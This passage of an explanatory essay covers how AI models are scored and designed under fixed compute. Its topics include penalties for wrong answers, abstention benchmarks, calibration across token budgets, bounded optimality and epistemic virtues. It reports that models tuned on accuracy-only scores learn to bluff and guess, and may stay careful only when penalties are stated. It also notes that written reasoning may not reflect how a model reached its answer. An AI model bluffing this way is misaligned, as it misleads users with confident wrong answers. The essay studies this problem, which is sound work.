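points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%.

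Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero. A wrong answer loses no points, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers who tune and select models by such scores end up with models that bluff, as students do in exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

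A token limit strengthens this incentive. Suppose the model in the invented test guesses on its 40 unfinished questions and gets a quarter of them right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score falls from 50 − 3 × 10 = 20 points to 60 − 3 × 40 = −60.

The penalty also changes how long the model should keep working. After 1,000 tokens its score was 40 − 3 × 5 = 25 points, so the second 1,000 tokens raised its accuracy but lowered its score by 5 points. If the model answers whenever it finishes, more tokens raise its score only while they add more than three right answers for each wrong one. It could avoid the loss by declining to answer when it doubts the answer it reached.

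Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and decline when mistakes are costly. In the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they tested this on 4,326 factual questions. They compared four models' normal answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. These are the average scores per question without and with the safeguard:

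| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would adopt the safeguard based on the penalised score but reject it based on accuracy alone. The safeguard's benefit comes mostly from how the penalty changes the scoring, because it also helped when the evaluators applied the same penalty without telling the models. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

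The experiment shows what accuracy scores reward, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause. Kalai and colleagues also point out, as an objection to their own proposal, that users rarely state a threshold. A model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions penalties, and keep bluffing in normal use. Tests with unstated penalties are closer to real use and can show whether a model treats a mistake about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for a useful answer qualified with "probably".

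*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out a related weakness of training with a single fixed penalty. The model learns only one threshold, so an earlier method had to train a separate model for each threshold. The paper instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly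 above zero.

The penalty changes the ranking. In a later table from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 came first on accuracy with 57% but third on net score with 20. These scores imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and left only about 6% unanswered. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, although it got fewer questions right.

Scores then rose quickly. Before the benchmark's update in November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 means it answered about 24% incorrectly. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the same answers would score 67 − 3 × 24 = −5. A model told about the higher penalty might decline more often, but a good net score at one threshold doesn't show that a model is safe to use at a stricter one.

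On the updated version, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy, with 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) adds that this is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That condition excludes models that decline almost everything. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

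Developers can also let models decline to answer questions on an existing test, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis has done this with the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

### Calibration and correction along the curve

A calibration figure also applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Suppose the model in the invented test reports 85% confidence in every answer it finishes, at either budget. At 1,000 tokens, 89% of these answers are right, so it is slightly underconfident. At 2,000 tokens, 83% are right, so it is slightly overconfident. The accuracy differs because the model finishes a different set of questions at each budget.

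To avoid this, an evaluator can ask for an answer and a confidence on every question at every checkpoint, so that the same 100 questions count each time. The evaluator can also plot average confidence and accuracy as separate lines next to the expected calibration error, since that error can shrink just because accuracy has risen.

The evaluator can also test forecasts made before the model starts, such as "an 80% chance of a right answer within 1,000 tokens". Jiang and colleagues score their forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If the right answer arrives in time, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; otherwise, it is 0.8² = 0.64. They score forecasts of wrong answers the same way, then average over every budget from 0 to 4,096 tokens. Their method scored 0.091, compared with 0.100 for forecasts that ignored both the question and how completion rates change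 as tokens accumulate. A separate statistical model makes the forecasts, but the same formula would work for a language model's forecasts about itself.

Averaging over easy and hard questions can hide errors that cancel out. Jiang and colleagues' predicted curves came close to the observed ones overall, but right answers arrived earlier than predicted on the easiest questions and later on the hardest. Separate curves for easy and hard questions would reveal these errors.

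Openness to correction needs its own figures, because accuracy shows only the net effect of a model's revisions. Here are two invented models with identical accuracy on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 1,000 tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Right at 4,000 tokens | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 5 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Right answers lost | 0 of 60 | 15 of 60 |

Model A rarely changes its answers and needs to reconsider them more often. Model B corrects half of its mistakes but also abandons a quarter of its right answers, so it would benefit from a better way to choose between its old and new answers.

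These figures measure how a model responds to its own further thinking, not to new evidence. To test its response to evidence, an evaluator could insert a relevant fact into the trace at different checkpoints and count how often the model corrects a wrong answer. Inserting a misleading statement at the same points would show whether the model weighs the evidence or accepts whatever is inserted. If the model corrects fewer answers when the fact comes later in the trace, it is becoming closed-minded as it thinks.

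### Why comparisons need equal budgets

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the token budget. Suppose one model scores 70% with 1,000 tokens and 75% with 10,000, while another scores 65% and 85%. Comparing the first at 10,000 tokens with the second at 1,000 would show a ten-point lead that comes partly from the extra tokens. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem when they pick examples of good and bad reasoning for a model to learn from. They compare only traces of the same length, so that the difference lies in the quality of the reasoning.

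Evaluators can easily leave something out of the budget. Zhang and colleagues' method raised Grok-3's final trip-planning score from 74.7% to 90.2%, but their budget counts only the tokens the model generates while reasoning, not the eight pairs of example traces the method puts in the prompt. Similarly, the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested calls the model three times per question, twice to answer and once to compare the answers. A fairer test would give the model without the safeguard the same number of calls, for instance to check its first answer.

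Two models that write the same number of tokens can also use different amounts of computation. Gemma4 31B uses all 31 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6 35B A3B uses only about 3 billion. If computation per token is proportional to the parameters in use, Qwen3.6 used about a sixth as much computation as Gemma4 on the maths questions, even though it wrote nearly twice as many tokens. Qwen3.6 got 94.8% of the questions right, and Gemma4 got 97.3%.

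Which budget to hold equal depends on what is scarce: tokens if the context window is the limit, seconds if someone is waiting, and money if the user pays per question. Artificial Analysis charts AA-Omniscience net scores against cost per task and lists the same model separately at different effort settings. Claude Fable 5.2 had accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest settings, so a user who mainly needs it to recall facts gains little by paying for the highest.

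## What designers should aim at when resources are fixed

Scores can show which of two programs does better with the same compute and memory, but designers also have to decide what counts as doing well. They can measure every program against an ideal Bayesian reasoner and try to get as close as those limits allow. They can look for the program that does best on the machine it will run on. They can also list the virtues of a good thinker and try to build them in.

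### The ideal reasoner as the standard

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends the study of ideal reasoners, who know every logical truth and update their beliefs instantly. Carr answers the objection that nobody ought to do the impossible by arguing that what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of outcomes and on which circumstances we treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because only the second treats her lateness as fixed. Similarly, a thinker ought never to forget evidence, but if it has forgotten some, its beliefs ought to fit what it remembers.

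On this view, ideal and bounded standards use the same ranking but treat different limits as fixed. Carr objects that bounded standards are partly conventional, like driving on the left, or else shift with the context. In one example, an imaginary person looks at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately concludes that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Lagrange proved this, so the inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on work by the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains this reaction by arguing that people can learn and check only a small set of rules. Many different sets would work equally well, so a community settles on one by convention.

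The choice of which limits to excuse looks arbitrary too. We excuse people for having small memories and slow minds, but not for wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. Yet all of these are common, and practice can improve both memory and people's judgement of their driving. Carr concludes that wherever we draw the line, we could have drawn it elsewhere. The ideal standard avoids this problem because it excuses no cognitive limits.

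### Which limits count

Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends bounded standards with five theses:

1. Limited abilities and the costs of thinking affect what it is rational to do.
2. We should pay at least as much attention to how people inquire as to the beliefs they end up with.
3. It is often rational to use *heuristics*, which are quick rules that ignore some of the evidence or some of what follows from it.
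4. Whether a heuristic is rational depends on the environment.
5. Many apparent biases are the result of rational thinking under limits.

Thorstad points out that none of these theses mentions social conventions. One can combine them with any goal, such as having accurate or coherent beliefs. The proposal is to excuse limits that belong to a thinker's *cognitive architecture*, the parts that stay constant over time and across tasks. Someone's working memory capacity is part of their architecture, but the beliefs they hold in working memory at a given moment are not. Wishful thinking is not excused, because the same architecture allows people to reason without it. Thorstad concedes that the line may not be perfectly sharp.

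A computer program's architecture clearly includes the speed and memory of its hardware. A language model's parameters are harder to classify. They usually stay constant after training, so by this definition they seem to be architecture, but then the standard would excuse any overconfidence that training produced.

This problem goes away if we judge the people who make each decision. A company buying chips can choose how much computation to pay for. The engineers who train a model must use those chips, but they can influence how overconfident the model becomes. Someone who uses the finished model can change only the prompt and the token budget. The limits shift with the context, as Carr says, but in each case it is a fact what the decision-maker can change.

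### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the machine part of the definition. Let M be the machine, L the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that a program will face environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the value of what happens when program l runs on M in that environment. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

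argmax over l in L of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the sum as large as possible. An ideal agent, by contrast, maximises over every possible way of responding to its observations, including those that no program could compute in time. A chess program that works out the perfect move may take 10^50 times too long, so under tournament rules it loses on time.

This definition avoids the regress of reasoning about how much to reason, because the designer compares whole programs and each program's value already reflects any time it spends on metareasoning.

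Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and sorts them into bins. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has sorted the current one. Its program runs one or more recognition procedures in order, and when time runs out, it uses the result of the best one that has finished. If the deadline is known, the bounded-optimal program is the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the bounded-optimal program is the procedure with the highest expected reward after that reduction.

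Letters arrive at irregular intervals, however, which makes the choice less obvious. In a small example of theirs, a short procedure takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a long one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the program runs all three in order, it has the short procedure's answer from second 2 and the medium one's from second 7, so its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of other programs, and of all of them on a machine twice as fast:

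| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Short procedure only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium procedure only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Long procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The long procedure is worse than the medium one on the original machine, but no program beats it on the faster machine. A designer who upgrades the hardware should therefore reconsider the software too.

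Designers who aim at bounded optimality usually cannot find the best program. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Designers therefore face their own version of Morton's metaresource catch, although they usually have more time and larger computers than the program will.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, for some constant factor, running the program on a machine faster by that factor would match the best program on the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems. The standard ignores constant factors in speed, much as complexity theory ignores them in running times. Russell and Subramanian construct programs that meet it whatever the time pressure. The doubling schedule for contract algorithms gives a comparable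 guarantee, because a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. But a factor of four may matter a great deal to an engineer who can't replace a robot's processor.

The philosopher Z Quanbeck raises a related objection in the discussion after Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. Thorstad's standard requires people to choose the best inquiry available to them, and Quanbeck argues that hardly anyone does. Thorstad replies that good options are often easy to identify even when the best one isn't, and that a theory could treat rationality as a matter of degree. Designers can take the same approach by testing any two programs to estimate V for each, then keeping the better one.

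### Deciding from a single sample

*Resource-rational analysis* applies bounded optimality to the human mind. Researchers specify a person's goal, environment and mental limits, work out the best strategy under those limits, and check whether people use it. As Thorstad explains, an older method, rational analysis, made only minimal assumptions about mental limits. Its successors try to model people's actual limits.

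In one of Thorstad's examples, the evidence makes a distant tree 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. Someone who always says "pine" in such cases will be right 70% of the time. But people often match the probabilities, saying "pine" about 70% of the time and "birch" about 30%. This would make sense if they don't know the 70% figure and have to estimate it by sampling from memory. Someone who draws one sample and goes with it says "pine" 70% of the time. Thorstad cites *One and Done?*, a 2014 paper by Vul and colleagues, for the idea that a single sample can be the rational choice when thinking takes a lot of effort or time is short.

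With one sample, the chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. With three samples and a majority vote, it is 61%. Suppose that acting on a decision takes as long as drawing ten samples, so that one decision takes 11 units of time with one sample and 13 with three:

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Right decisions per 1,000 units of time | Right minus wrong decisions per 1,000 units |
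|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 52.7 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 47.2 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 42.3 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 38.2 | 17.6 |

One sample gives the most right decisions per unit of time. Three samples would do better than one only if acting took at least as long as drawing about 34 samples. But this assumes that mistakes lose nothing except time. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains, five samples is best.

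Deciding faster also makes the decision-maker's confidence less informative. With five samples, it can tell a 5 to 0 vote from a 3 to 2 vote, but with one sample every vote is 1 to 0, so it could stay calibrated only by always reporting 58%, like the forecaster who says 60% every time. A program that is bounded-optimal for making fast choices may therefore have no informative confidence to report, unless the designer's measure of value rewards it.

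### Does getting closer to the ideal always help?

Some philosophers rank limited thinkers by their distance from the ideal. According to Carr, Julia Staffel holds such a view, which implies that moving some probabilities closer to the ideal without moving any further away is always an improvement.

Suppose an ideal reasoner would give a claim 60% and its negation 40%, while a program gives them 30% and 70%. The program has time to correct only the first number, so it ends up with 60% and 70%. This halves its average squared distance from the ideal probabilities, from 0.09 to 0.045. But a bookmaker can then sell it a bet that pays $1 on each side for a total of $1.30, and since only one bet will pay out, the program is certain to lose 30 cents. The correction helps if the program has to forecast the claim, but hurts if it has to trade with someone who can exploit the inconsistency.

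Carr agrees that the second-best option need not be the one closest to the best. Even someone who defends the ideal standard can therefore reject the advice to imitate the ideal reasoner as closely as possible. Among Leung's spinner learners, for example, the one that follows all three colours resembles a Bayesian more than the one that ignores blue, but it is right less often.

A common proposal is that an open-minded reasoner gives every coherent hypothesis a probability above zero, including the hypothesis that it is a brain in a vat. Greco (2025) objects in *Humility and Complexity* that this forces a limited thinker to manage an impossibly large set of possibilities. An ideal for unlimited reasoners may be of little use in designing a limited one, just as knowing the ideal way for a bird to flap its wings may be of little use in designing an aeroplane with rigid wings.

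Greco suggests instead that a thinker should first choose a small set of relevant possibilities and then use probabilities within that set. Choosing this set is difficult, as a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows. A robot has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot is built to work out all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as the effect on the colour of the walls. A third tries to list all the irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them, and it is also still busy when the bomb goes off. Greco thinks being open-minded consists mainly of choosing the right possibilities to consider.

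The ideal Bayesian is a poor design for a program that has to choose what to consider, but it can still be a good standard for evaluating one. If designers know the true probabilities in a simulated test, they can measure how much worse the program's log loss is than the ideal's without requiring the program to reason the same way.

### When a simple rule beats a complex one

Heuristics save time, but Thorstad argues that they can be worth using even when time doesn't matter, because they can be more accurate than complex rules. This is known as the *less is more* effect. A complex rule can *overfit*, which means it fits random variation in its data as if it were a real pattern.

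Imagine a delivery company that wants to estimate the average journey time in each of 1,000 districts. The true averages differ between districts with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and individual journeys within a district vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The company could use one average for the whole city, a separate average for each district, or a mixture of the two. If it has n records per district and gives the district's own average a weight of w, the average squared error is

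w² × 100/n + (1 − w)² × 9

(This treats the city average as known exactly, because it rests on so many records.) The weight that minimises the error is 9 / (9 + 100/n). The results are:

| Method | Error with 4 records per district | Error with 25 records per district |
|---|---|---|
| City average only | 9 | 9 |
| Separate district averages | 25 | 4 |
| Best mixture | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Mixture that assumes districts differ by 10 minutes instead of 3 | 16.4 | 3.7 |

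With four records per district, the city average is much more accurate than separate district averages, and the program stores one number instead of 1,000. The separate averages become more accurate when each district has 25 records.

The best mixture beats both, so the less-is-more effect shows only that ignoring evidence can be better than misusing it, not that an ideal reasoner would benefit from ignoring it. A program that tries to calculate the best mixture but starts from a false assumption does worse than the city average when data are scarce. Complex methods are therefore worth their computation only if there is enough data or prior knowledge to set them up properly.

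### Virtues to build in

In March 2026, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, proposed a list of properties for AI systems that gather, judge and spread knowledge:

- *Competence*: the system knows its subject, keeps its knowledge up to date, tells fact from opinion and speculation, and checks the reliability of its sources, including other AI agents.
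- *Falsifiability*: it can show what evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion false.
- *Virtuous behaviour*: it avoids false statements, is honest about the limits of its knowledge, and seeks accuracy and revises its beliefs instead of being dogmatic.

The virtues are defined by what a system reliably does, so a system can have them whether or not it has beliefs or motives like a person's. This definition is looser than Morton's, since some of these behaviours could come from following a simple rule.

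Marchal and colleagues discuss several trade-offs that involve drawbacks for users. A system that encourages critical thinking may annoy users who want a quick answer, and detailed explanations can be hard to follow. Marchal and colleagues do not estimate how much computation or memory each virtue needs, or say which to give up first when there isn't enough for all of them.

*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that a competent AI system needs both reliable faculties, such as face recognition, and responsible habits, such as curiosity and humility. A system with only the faculties would be limited to situations in which they happen to be reliable, while one with only the habits would be very inefficient because it would have to sort through raw data by deliberate reasoning. The abstract does not cover how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

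The earlier cases suggest that epistemic virtues differ widely in how much compute and memory they need. Stating a confidence takes a language model only a few tokens once it has learned to do so. Recognising which questions it can answer may take more memory than storing the answers. Keeping the evidence for each conclusion uses up an agent's context window, and checking sources takes computation on every question.

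Suppose an agent can generate 12,000 tokens a minute. It needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question and another 3,000 to check the answer against other sources. Without checking, it answers 12 questions a minute and gets 80% right, or 9.6 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones. With checking, it answers three and gets 95% right, or 2.85 right answers and 0.15 wrong ones. If each right answer gains one point and an unanswered question gains nothing, checking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than three points. Checking would make sense for questions about drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

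### Who chooses the environment

Which program is best depends on the problems it will face and the value of its results. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the designer specifies both.

Small changes in these assumptions can change which strategy is better. With Leung's spinner at I = 1.5, ignoring blue is better if the spinner is equally likely to favour each of the three colours, but following all three is better once the probability that it favours blue rises from 33% to just over 38%.

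The problem is worse for general-purpose AI agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that these agents work with tools and in environments for which nobody specified a complete model in advance. Their designers therefore can't list every environment with its probability, but they can test a program on a range of plausible environments and look at its worst result as well as its average. Following all three of the spinner's colours gives a much better worst result, with 42.9% of guesses right compared with none.

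Using the ideal Bayesian as the standard doesn't avoid this choice, because someone has to choose the Bayesian's starting probabilities. Carr describes two observers studying quokkas, small Australian marsupials. One needs to see 23 with black noses, and none without, to become 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses. The other needs only 19. Carr suggests that neither rule may have a better claim to lead to the truth, but has doubts about this particular argument. Evidence can eventually lead such observers to agree, but a learner with little compute or memory may have to act long before that happens.

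### Can users trust a system tuned to its machine?

Carr argues that people can learn from each other's testimony only if they largely share standards of reasoning. A program tuned to its hardware may use rules that no person would use. Like the imaginary mathematician, it might go straight from the axioms to a theorem. Even if the program is always right, a user who sees only its conclusion can't tell whether it followed a reliable rule or made a lucky guess.

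A record of testing can let users rely on a program without sharing its methods, just as passengers can rely on an autopilot without understanding it. But the tests have to match the user's situation. If an online service gives each question less computation at busy times, results from tests run at quiet times may not apply then.

Marchal and colleagues recommend another remedy, which is to give users an explanation they can check. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that users may ignore a complex explanation or trust an answer more merely because it comes with one.

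A deeper problem is that the designer and the user may measure value differently. In the tree example, a service that gets paid for every right answer and loses nothing for wrong ones would draw one sample per decision, while users who suffer equally from mistakes would want five. The service could be bounded-optimal by its own measure and still serve its users badly.

Designers can look for the best program among those that meet minimum requirements, such as a maximum error rate. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Designers can then use bounded optimality to calculate how much such a requirement reduces the number of correct answers. If the agent that answers 12 questions a minute must get at least 90% of its answers right, it has to check its answers, and its output falls from 9.6 correct answers a minute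 to 2.85. The people who set the requirement can then decide whether the extra reliability is worth the unanswered questions, or whether to pay for a faster machine.
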